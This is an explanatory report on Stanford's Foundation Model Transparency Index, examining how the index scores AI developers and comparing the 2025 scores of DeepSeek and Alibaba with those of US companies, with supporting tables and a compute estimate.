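# Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index on Chinese and US AI developers

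## How the Index scores companies, and its first two editions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a recurring assessment of what AI companies tell the public about the large models they build. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, which people then adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's chatbot. A team based at Stanford University published the Index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. For each company, the researchers answer 100 yes-or-no questions about its public disclosures and award one point for every yes. The third edition was the first to include Chinese developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, against a mean of 40.69 across 13 companies.

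### Purpose and authors

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) argued that social media companies had kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data, that harm had followed, and that AI developers seemed to be going the same way. One of their examples was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company said it would not describe the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset. The researchers borrowed a method from the social sciences called a composite index, which combines many small observations into a score for a broad concept, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does for countries.

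The researchers also want the scores to induce companies to disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, states this aim and lists the institutions behind the project: Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the MIT Media Lab, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A board of five academics and practitioners, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, advises the team; two of the five work at Stanford and Princeton. Because the researchers hope to change what companies do, they write to the companies, discuss draft scores with them and accept new disclosures during the scoring process.

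Wan and colleagues disclose that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. They also disclose past or present industry ties for three other authors: Percy Liang (Google, Microsoft and Together AI), Sayash Kapoor (Meta) and Shayne Longpre (Google). The Stanford centers that house the Index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer in 2025. Wan and colleagues say these partnerships did not affect the results.

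### From question to point

The Index scores companies on 100 questions, called indicators. Each has a name, a short definition, notes on what will satisfy it and, since 2025, an example answer. The researchers drew the original set from the literature on AI and from social media, where consumer protection has had longer to mature, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Related indicators form subdomains, such as compute or usage data, and the subdomains are grouped into three domains. The upstream domain (34 indicators in 2025) covers the data, labor, computing power and money used to build a model. The model domain (30) covers the model's properties, capabilities, risks and release. The downstream domain (36) covers who uses the model, under what rules and with what effects.

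Every indicator carries equal weight, and there is no partial credit. In 2025, all 13 companies published their terms of use, but only IBM and Writer, a US company that sells models to businesses, published what their models cost to build. Both disclosures earned the same credit. The researchers score each company on its flagship model, which they choose based on the resources behind it, its capabilities and its effect on society.

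Transparency in this sense differs from openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if anyone can download its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A company is transparent if it tells the public a good deal about its practices. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek-R1, for example, but you can't tell from the weights which books and web pages DeepSeek trained it on, or how many people use it. "Open weights" is only one of the Index's 100 indicators, so a company with a closed model, available only through its own or a partner's service, can in principle earn the other 99.

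On the indicator "Compute hardware for final training run", one company narrowly earned the point and another narrowly missed it. To earn it, a company must disclose "the amount and type of hardware" on which it trained its flagship model. The notes, which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces, require the number of chips only to one significant figure. A company does not earn the point if it names the chips it generally uses but not the ones it used for this model, or if it names the chips but not how many. It does not have to describe how the chips are connected. The sample answer is "Our model was trained using 1000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs." GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which most developers train large models.

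DeepSeek earned the point. Its paper on DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it made R1, describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, and its later paper in *Nature* lists 512 of the same chips for the R1 stage. Meta did not earn it, although it disclosed in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million GPU hours on Nvidia H100s. That gives the type of chip and the total work but not the number of chips, since 7.38 million hours could mean 10,000 chips for a month or 5,000 for two. The scorers were careless to write that Meta had given neither the number nor the type, but the zero is still right under the notes. Meta also lost the neighboring point on training duration, which requires calendar time as well as chip hours.

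The scorers have to judge how much they will calculate from what a company discloses. For DeepSeek's training duration, they combined figures from two papers, arrived at 67 days and awarded the point. For the amount of compute, which a company should normally report in floating point operations (the elementary calculations a chip performs), they noted that the figure could be estimated from DeepSeek's GPU hours but gave zero because DeepSeek had not stated it. The distinction is defensible, because estimating compute requires assumptions about how to convert chip hours into operations while working out the duration is mostly multiplication, but another pair of scorers might have decided differently.

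Developers can earn some points without disclosing the information itself. A developer that rents computing power may not know how much energy or water a training run used, or how much carbon it emitted. Since 2025, it can earn these points by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the party that has it, such as the cloud provider. Other points have similar allowances. A developer can earn the point on data labor, the paid human work of creating or labeling training data, by stating that it does not know the workers' conditions, and the point on payments for licensed data by stating that a contract forbids disclosure.

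Under this rule, a company can therefore earn a point for candor without publishing the number. Writer earned every usage-data point in 2025 even though, according to Wan and colleagues, no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer, like IBM, had said that it lacks key information from the businesses that deploy its models, which presumably explains its points. DeepSeek said nothing about energy, carbon or water and scored zero on all three. It trains on its own cluster, so it could hardly have attributed the missing data to a cloud provider.

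### The editions of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the researchers gathered all the information themselves by searching the public documents of ten companies: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. They followed a fixed protocol, scored what they found and sent the scores to the companies for rebuttal. All ten replied, and eight contested some of their scores. The mean score was 37 out of 100. Meta scored highest with 54, for Llama 2, and Amazon lowest with 12. At least one company earned the point on 82 of the 100 indicators, so Bommasani and colleagues concluded that most of the missing disclosures were already feasible. The three developers with downloadable flagship models averaged 53% on the upstream indicators, while the closed developers averaged 9%, a pattern that recurs in the later editions.

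Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators. Companies now submitted their own reports, which could include facts they had never published. The mean score rose to 58 and the top score to 85.

Much of that rise came from asking companies for information. Each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and Stanford CRFM (2024) notes that four or more companies gave new details about compute, energy or synthetic (model-generated) training data. New information accounted for roughly half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Some of it was modest. Several companies, for example, clarified that they used no human labor to create training data. The gain was real because the public learned this information, but it was limited to companies that chose to answer.

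Companies disclosed little about their training data in both editions, scoring poorly on copyright, licenses and personal information in the data. In 2023, no company earned a point for identifying the people who created its data, for the data's copyright and license status, or for measures to limit copyright problems. Companies also disclosed little about their models' effects on society. The impact subdomain averaged 11% that year, the lowest of all subdomains, and no developer reported which sectors or regions its model affected. Stanford HAI now lists training data, training compute, the use of models and their impact on society as the four topics on which the whole industry is opaque. Many of these have been opaque in all three editions.

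### The 2025 edition and its Chinese companies

Neither of the first two editions scored a Chinese developer. Wan and colleagues say they added Chinese developers in the 2025 edition because Chinese models had become much more capable within a year, and so mattered more to the industry, and because they wanted to cover different regions, types of company and kinds of model. They also rewrote most of the indicators for this edition. In late April 2025 they contacted 23 developers, with outside help in approaching the Chinese ones.

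At least five of the 23 companies were Chinese, and none of those five submitted a report. Zhipu AI did not respond, and Baidu and 01.AI declined. The researchers still scored Alibaba and DeepSeek, as leading Chinese developers, along with four others that they considered too significant to leave out: Anthropic and xAI for their position at the technical frontier, Midjourney for image models and Mistral for Europe. Among the companies that declined, one said that its team was too busy, one that this kind of transparency does not suit a business that sells to enterprises, and one that it does not see itself as an AI developer. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason, so it is unknown why Baidu and 01.AI declined. Because the researchers picked Alibaba and DeepSeek for their prominence, the two scores are a poor basis for estimating how the rest of the Chinese industry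 would fare.

That left seven company-prepared reports and six team-prepared ones, which Stanford CRFM (2025) has published side by side.

| Company | Headquarters | Flagship model | Weights | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team |
| Amazon | US | Nova Premier | Closed | Company |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team |
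| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team |
| Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company |
| IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company |
| Meta | US | Llama 4 | Open | Company |
| Midjourney | US | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team |
| OpenAI | US | o3 | Closed | Company |
| Writer | US | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company |
| xAI | US | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team |

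The seven companies had four weeks to address all 100 indicators and could request up to two more weeks. For the other six, the researchers searched company websites, code repositories, research papers, filings with regulators and model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish only some of their documentation in English, so a Chinese-speaking author annotated the rest and made an extra round of searches for both companies.

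The team also used an AI agent to search for documents on the same six companies. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, one of the models under assessment, and could make up to ten searches per indicator on the company's own sites. Researchers checked its results, and no AI system decided a score. On average, the agent missed relevant material on 8 indicators per company and found material that the humans had overlooked on 13. For Alibaba, both figures were 16, and 14 of the 16 indicators on which the agent found overlooked material were downstream, more than for any other company. The human search alone would evidently have yielded little on Alibaba's policies and services, which companies tend to describe on scattered web pages rather than in one technical report. The team included the relevant material from both searches in the reports.

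Two researchers then independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4%, compared with about 85% in each earlier edition, and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. That level of agreement suggests that the criteria are clear, but it does not show whether the search missed any documents, because two scorers who lack the same document will agree on a zero.

Finally, all the companies, including the six that had submitted nothing, saw their draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. Many then exchanged long emails or held calls with the team. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek, but not Alibaba, as companies that took part in this phase without having prepared a report. Alibaba finished six points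 behind DeepSeek.

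## The case that DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose less than US developers

DeepSeek and Alibaba finished eighth and tenth of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition.

| Company | Country | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | 95 | Company |
| Writer | US | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | US | 46 | Index team |
| Google | US | 41 | Company |
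| Amazon | US | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | US | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | US | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | France | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | US | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | US | 14 | Index team |

Stanford CRFM concludes that DeepSeek and Alibaba "score poorly" even though they release their models' weights. Stanford HAI groups them with Meta as influential open developers that are "quite opaque".

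### What the averages show

The nine US companies average 43 points and the two Chinese companies 29. Most of that gap comes from IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses. Wan and colleagues point out that the US mean falls to 36.5 without IBM. Without Writer as well, it falls to 31.4, only about two points above the Chinese mean.

But this removes only the top of the US range, and US companies also have the two lowest scores. If xAI and Midjourney are excluded too, the remaining five (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) average 38.4, more than nine points above the Chinese mean. Four of those five score 3 to 14 points higher than DeepSeek, and Meta scores one point lower. So the large US developers tend to score higher, though the gap is smaller than in the headline averages.

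### Where the points are lost

DeepSeek and Alibaba scored close to zero in six subdomains, which together have 34 indicators. Two of these subdomains, "Risks" and "Model mitigations", belong to the model domain. "Risks" covers the harms a company considered, its tests for them and any outside evaluators. "Model mitigations" covers what the company did in training to reduce those harms, how well that worked, and how the company protects the weights from theft.

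The other four are downstream. Usage data and impact cover how much people use the model and which products, businesses and governments rely on it. Post-deployment monitoring includes incident reporting and rewards for finding flaws. Downstream mitigations are safeguards for products and customers. The table converts Wan and colleagues' percentages into points.

| Subdomain (number of indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
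|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks (5) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Model mitigations (5) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact (7) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Post-deployment monitoring (7) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Downstream mitigations (5) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All six (34) | 2 | 2 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Remaining indicators (66) | 30 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 12 |

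On the 34 indicators covering safety and what happens after release, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned 2 points, against 21 for Anthropic and 19 for OpenAI. DeepSeek outscored all five US companies in the table on the other 66 indicators, which include everything about data and computing power.

The US companies vary widely. xAI also earned 2 points, and Google did no better than DeepSeek on risks. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time.

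DeepSeek gets its one point on risks for a document on its website about how its models work, which lists hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It gets its point on mitigations for stating that it used reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards preferred answers, to make R1 less harmful. Stanford CRFM is right to give DeepSeek zero on safety tests, because the indicator requires results at release, but its comment that "No information is provided about risk evaluations" is too sweeping. The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, which the scorers cite for other indicators, contains a safety evaluation of R1, although the paper appeared in September 2025, eight months after the model.

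Alibaba earned no points on either subject. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* mentions "scattered references to general safety considerations" but no list of risks, test results or account of mitigations. Seven of the 13 companies state risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would delay or block a release, but DeepSeek and Alibaba do not.

DeepSeek's website has a "report a vulnerability" button that opens an email to its security address. The index's two indicators on security and misuse incidents also require a company to say how quickly it will respond and whether it will publish the outcome. DeepSeek says neither, so it missed both points. The researchers found nothing from Alibaba on either indicator.

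The reasoning behind one of DeepSeek's zeros is doubtful. A company earns the point for the safe harbor indicator by disclosing its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith, and a clear statement that it offers them no protection is enough. DeepSeek's terms forbid users to probe its systems for vulnerabilities without permission. Stanford CRFM gave zero because the terms "deny the ability to carry out vulnerability research", but that is an objection to the policy, not to whether DeepSeek disclosed it. The zero is easier to defend on the grounds that the terms cover software and networks and do not explain how DeepSeek would treat someone who tests the model's behavior.

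Alibaba scored zeros on usage and impact, though it has published a fair amount of information about both. It has announced more than 300 million downloads of its Qwen models, more than 200 million users in China for its assistant Quark, and over 90,000 business deployments, and has named several corporate customers. None of this met the criteria, which require monthly queries for each main channel, monthly users of the top five products, and the split between consumers and businesses. Promotional totals for a whole family of models also don't show how much people use Qwen 3. Still, Alibaba disclosed more in these areas than DeepSeek did, and the scores don't reflect that.

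Both companies score higher on the rules for their services. Each earned 3 of 5 points on acceptable use, the same as OpenAI and one more than Meta. Model behavior policy covers the behavior a company wants from its model and whether users can see the model's reasoning. DeepSeek earned 3 of 4 points there, the same as Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Alibaba earned 2. Each also earned a point for government commitments, by taking part in the China AI Safety and Security Commitments, but none for internal oversight or whistleblower protection. Of the 36 downstream points, DeepSeek earned 7, the fewest of any company, and Alibaba earned 8, compared with a mean of 17.8.

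DeepSeek and Alibaba received the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, with both earning 23 and both missing 65. According to Wan and colleagues, no pair of companies matches more closely. Midjourney and xAI also agree on 88, but their scores of 14 points each guaranteed agreement on at least 72, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's scores guaranteed agreement on only 42.

Alibaba earned only three points that DeepSeek did not. The first was for its versioning protocol, which gives customers 30 days' or three months' notice before Alibaba retires a model. The second was for safeguards it offers outside developers, such as a content-moderation service, and the third was for those it offers enterprise customers, such as private network connections. All three come from Alibaba's cloud business, and DeepSeek has nothing comparable.

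### Who prepared the reports

DeepSeek and Alibaba probably scored lower because neither prepared its own report. The seven reports prepared by companies average 54 points, and the six prepared by the Index team average 25. DeepSeek scored seven points above the average for team-prepared reports, and Alibaba scored one point above it.

Wan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to facts that companies had never published or that outsiders would struggle to find. Filling in the form may also raise a company's score. On at least a dozen of the 34 indicators in the table above, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks something, such as a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) or a contract with an outside risk evaluator. A company may well say this on a form, but few would publish it unprompted, so a search will rarely find it.

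Anthropic is a counterexample because it also left its report to the researchers but scored 46, including 21 of the 34 points in the weak areas. Both Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to their draft scores, so DeepSeek also had an opportunity to add missing statements. The reporting method also matters least where the Chinese companies are weakest. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that prepared their own reports earned the point, compared with 22% of the downstream indicators and 17% of the model indicators.

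Wan and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the method from a general reluctance to disclose. They picked six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, where a search should find it: training code, open weights, a change log, terms of use, the model's intermediate reasoning, and guidance on responsible use. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. Since companies can't earn these points by reporting unpublished facts, the gap suggests that companies that prepared no report are less forthcoming in general.

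That gap is proportionally much smaller than the one between 54 and 25, though, so the method probably explains much of the rest. DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned four of the six points, about midway between the two groups, and missed those for training code and guidance. Six indicators are far too few to correct any company's total, but they give no sign that these two are unusually secretive about information that is easy to find by searching.

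### Language and Western assumptions

Wan and colleagues concede that searching Google in English may have missed some of what non-US companies disclose, particularly about usage, impact and accountability. They add that the whole team works in the United States and may have built US or Western ideas into the indicators. For instance, Chinese companies may work with their government in other ways that let officials oversee them.

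DeepSeek made a similar argument in its reply to the scorers. It wrote that China relies on legislation and regulatory oversight rather than solely on companies' voluntary promises, and that "participation in commitments should not be used as a direct basis for comparison." DeepSeek still received the point for government commitments.

The researchers did find some material written for China. DeepSeek's user agreement, whose list of banned content includes subverting state power and insulting martyrs, earned it the point for explaining how it enforces its rules. There is less evidence that they found such material for Alibaba. Nearly all the pages that the scorers list for its 36 downstream indicators are in English, and most come from Alibaba Cloud's international site. The list shows little sign of the extra round of searches by a Chinese-speaking author. Alibaba has such a large business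 in China that it very likely publishes more about its services in Chinese, so its score may well be a few points too low.

Language is a weaker excuse for the missing safety tests, because both companies describe their models in technical papers written in English. Alibaba's paper on Qwen 3 reports results on dozens of capability tests, and Alibaba could have included safety results there too.

The Index measures public disclosure, so documents filed with Chinese regulators would not have raised either score unless the public could read them. That rule is reasonable for a transparency index, but it means that a zero on risk evaluation is not evidence that a company ran no tests or that officials never saw the results.

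### Other Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Alibaba are a small sample of a large industry. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) profiles four Chinese families of open-weight models and describes a wide range of developers behind them, including Baidu, which used to keep its models closed and now releases the weights of some. Wan and colleagues say their data cannot support fine-grained conclusions about geography, so their main regional comparison is between US companies and all others. The close match between DeepSeek and Alibaba might reflect a habit common among Chinese developers, or it might reflect the same gaps in the search.

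The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, adds a third Chinese company, Z.ai. This is the current name of Zhipu AI, which never answered the Stanford team's invitation. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators of safety practice, with scores from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

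| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
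| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the five US companies average 1.78. All three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment, and the Future of Life Institute notes that none of them has published a safety framework, which explains how a developer will identify and control severe risks. DeepSeek ranks below Alibaba here but above it in the Stanford scores. The difference makes sense because the institute gives no credit for the details about data and computing power that put DeepSeek ahead in Stanford's index.

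These grades are only a partly independent check. They measure safety practice as well as disclosure, and they rest largely on public material and a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Companies that answer the survey therefore have an advantage here too, though it did little for Z.ai, which finished a hundredth of a point above Alibaba even though the institute calls it "more transparent than its Chinese peers". The information-sharing grade also partly reflects participation in European Union and G7 schemes, so the objection about Western assumptions applies again, even though one of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

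## The case that they disclose more about how models are built

DeepSeek and Alibaba compare better on the upstream domain, which covers what goes into a model. DeepSeek earned 11 of the 34 upstream points, behind only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Alibaba earned 6, the median for the 13 companies. The four closed US frontier labs (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) averaged just over 3 points.

The table gives upstream points for the two Chinese companies and five large US developers, plus points for two subdomains of the model domain that also concern how a model is built.

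| Subdomain (number of indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Google | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Data processing (3) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data properties (5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute (9) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Methods (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost and staffing (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
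| All upstream (34) | 11 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nine US companies average about 9 upstream points and the two Chinese companies 8.5, so the scores don't show that Chinese companies in general disclose more about how they build models. IBM, which earned all 34 points, and Writer, which earned at least 18, raise the US average. Google and Meta also scored higher than Alibaba. The case is therefore strong for DeepSeek compared with the closed labs, but weaker for Alibaba.

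### Training data and labor

Both Chinese companies disclose how much training data they used. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. Only three other companies, IBM, Meta and Writer, earned the index's point for this disclosure. Google's entire answer was "We do not disclose this," according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

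DeepSeek and Alibaba also name the models that generated their synthetic data. Alibaba used one earlier Qwen model to extract text from PDF documents and others to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, exercises and code. DeepSeek started R1's training on a few thousand worked solutions that human annotators had tidied up. Some of the solutions came from R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor. Google earned the same two points for synthetic data but named only the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families.

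Neither Chinese company discloses much about where the rest of its data came from. They name no public datasets, no web crawler and no licensed sources. Alibaba lists the 119 languages and dialects in its data but not their shares. It appears to have a licensing deal with the state broadcaster China Media Group, but Stanford CRFM found nothing about licensed data in Alibaba's own documents. Someone asked on GitHub for the name of DeepSeek's crawler and got no answer.

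DeepSeek is more forthcoming in the supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1. It says it trained V3's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books". It also volunteers, as few developers would, that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. But it doesn't say where it got the e-books, which is partly why Stanford CRFM gave it no point for its data acquisition methods.

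Google and Anthropic did slightly better on data acquisition, largely by describing their practices toward website owners and users. Google tells publishers how to keep their pages out of Gemini's training data and tells account holders whether it trains on their data. Anthropic earned the point for acquisition methods because of a passage in the Claude 4 system card, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The passage lists Anthropic's sources as public web pages, non-public data from third parties, paid contractors and labeling services, users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself.

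That point depended on small differences in wording. Google gave a broadly similar list but lost the point because it wrote "for example", which left open whether the list was complete. OpenAI's list, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, also covers the web, partners, users and human trainers. It begins with "including", which may be why OpenAI got zero. None of the three companies says how much data came from each source, so a reader learns little more from Anthropic than from the other two.

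The scoring of data processing looks inconsistent. DeepSeek earned two of the three points for a general statement on its website that it filters out hate speech, pornography, spam and possible copyright infringement, and reviews its data for bias. Alibaba earned none, although it explains in its Qwen 3 report that it labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix its training data. The scorers objected that Alibaba had not described how it processed its pretraining text, but this passage does describe that. A strict scorer could deny Alibaba the points because its account is incomplete, but DeepSeek's is no more complete. Scoring the two the same way would raise Alibaba to 8 upstream points or lower DeepSeek to 9.

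Both companies scored zero on all three data labor indicators. Each mentions human annotators in its technical papers, but neither says who employs them, what they earn or what instructions they get. Google also scored zero, because it described general guidelines, such as paying above the local living wage, rather than the conditions of the people who worked on Gemini 2.5.

IBM earned every upstream point, including the one for workers' pay, location and protections. AI21 Labs evidently earned that point too. It missed only one of the 12 data acquisition indicators, which must be the one for naming licensed data sources, because Wan and colleagues report that only IBM named them. Either company could have earned the point on workers without publishing pay rates, since a company also gets it by saying it doesn't know.

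### Computing power and cost

DeepSeek's clearest lead is on computing power. It earned 4 of the 9 points by disclosing its training duration, its hardware, who owned the hardware and how it divided its computing time. Only IBM and Writer did better, with all 9. Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. Google named its chips and disclosed that it used several groups of 8,960 of them, but not how many groups, so it earned only the point for disclosing that it used its own hardware.

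One of DeepSeek's four points, for internal allocation, was awarded generously. A company is supposed to report the computing power given to each team, but DeepSeek reported it by training stage: 2.66 million GPU hours for V3's main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text it can handle, and so on down to 41,000 for the last stage of R1. These figures are useful, but they leave out failed experiments and don't show what share went to safety. If DeepSeek lost this point and its two points for data processing, its upstream score would fall to 8, level with Google's.

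Alibaba earned one point for compute, which was generous. The scorers inferred from a help page describing Qwen as "independently developed by Alibaba Cloud" that the company trained on its own cloud. Alibaba reports that one of its training methods needs a tenth of the GPU hours of another, but it gives the hours only for a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than its largest.

In the other direction, DeepSeek got no point for its total training compute, which anyone can estimate from what it published. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The estimate is therefore:

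6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Readers can check that compute total against DeepSeek's GPU hours. Dividing the total by 2.66 million GPU hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a plausible speed for the H800.

The scorers have a technical reason to insist on a stated figure. The indicator covers every training stage, but the calculation covers only the main run. The later stages, including R1's, took about another 271,000 GPU hours. At the same rate, they would bring the total to about 3.6 × 10²⁴, though they probably ran less efficiently. The Index requires one significant figure, and the total could round to either 3 or 4 × 10²⁴. That uncertainty is still small compared with what outsiders face with the closed labs.

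The same method works for Alibaba. Its largest Qwen 3 model uses 22 billion parameters per token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than for DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba also scored zero on this indicator. Google disclosed neither the parameter count nor the token count for Gemini 2.5, so outsiders can't do this calculation, and Google scored zero too. The indicator therefore gives the same score to Alibaba, whose figure outsiders can estimate to within perhaps 10 or 20%, and Google, whose figure they can only guess at.

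Cost is a similar case, though the zero is easier to defend here. DeepSeek reported $5.576 million for V3, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, and $294,000 for R1. Stanford CRFM denied the point because these figures cover only computing. They leave out staff, data and earlier experiments, which can cost more than the final run. IBM, which earned the point, put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, of which only $2 million was for the final pretraining run. Writer also earned it, with a rougher figure of $7–8 million, including about $1.5 million for research and development.

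Alibaba disclosed nothing about cost, and Google called its figure "highly confidential business information". Google also argued that combining compute figures with parameter counts and details of the architecture and data would help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. DeepSeek has published most of those details, which shows that a leading developer can. Google could still lose something by doing the same, because it sells access to its model while DeepSeek gives its model away.

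DeepSeek may also have chosen what to disclose with its reputation in mind. Its low training cost, which the V3 report called "economical", was a selling point. Naming the source of its e-books would bring no such benefit and might invite lawsuits. Wan and colleagues say that developers in general keep quiet about data partly because of copyright litigation, and about compute partly because of commercial competition. DeepSeek's disclosures fit the first explanation better than the second.

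### What the technical reports add

DeepSeek and Alibaba earned the points for listing their training stages and explaining the purpose of each. Google also earned them by naming three stages (filtered pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback) and briefly describing its approach to safety training.

DeepSeek's papers explain how it made R1. It fine-tuned V3's base model on worked solutions, trained the result with reinforcement learning, and used that model to generate a larger set of examples. It then retrained the base model on those examples and ran reinforcement learning again. The papers also describe R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, and report that it tended to mix languages and produce text that was hard to read. Alibaba's report breaks pretraining into three phases and gives the approximate number of tokens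 in each: over 30 trillion of general text, about 5 trillion with more science and code, and hundreds of billions in long documents. Another developer could learn much more from either account than from Google's list, but all three companies earned the same two points.

The other US companies published less documentation or published it later. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. DeepSeek wasn't always prompt either. Five of its 11 upstream points draw on the *Nature* paper and supplement. If these had come out even a few months later, the scorers would have known much less about how DeepSeek developed R1 from V3.

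The two Chinese companies also earned 3 of the 4 points for model information by disclosing basic properties such as size, the detailed architecture, and the models from which they derived their flagships. They missed only the point for disclosing how fast the model runs and how much computing power it uses on specified hardware. Anthropic earned the point for derivation, and Google, OpenAI and xAI earned none. Google disclosed what Gemini 2.5 takes in and puts out and its general type of architecture, but not its size or components.

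These points largely follow from releasing the weights. A developer has to supply a configuration file for others to run the model, and this file reveals the architecture and, in effect, the size. Meta, which also releases its weights, earned the same three points. The lead on model information is real, but it reflects the decision to release weights rather than a wider habit of documentation.

Both companies listed the skills they targeted in the last phase of training, which the four closed labs did not. But neither released the code and prompts outsiders would need to check all its test results, or measured how many test questions also appeared in its training data. Alibaba had reported this overlap for Qwen 2, but not for Qwen 3. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release its training code.

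### Open and closed developers

The five companies with open-weight flagship models average 50 points overall, and the eight with closed ones average 35. Wan and colleagues found that the open developers scored higher in all three domains, with the largest gap in the upstream domain.

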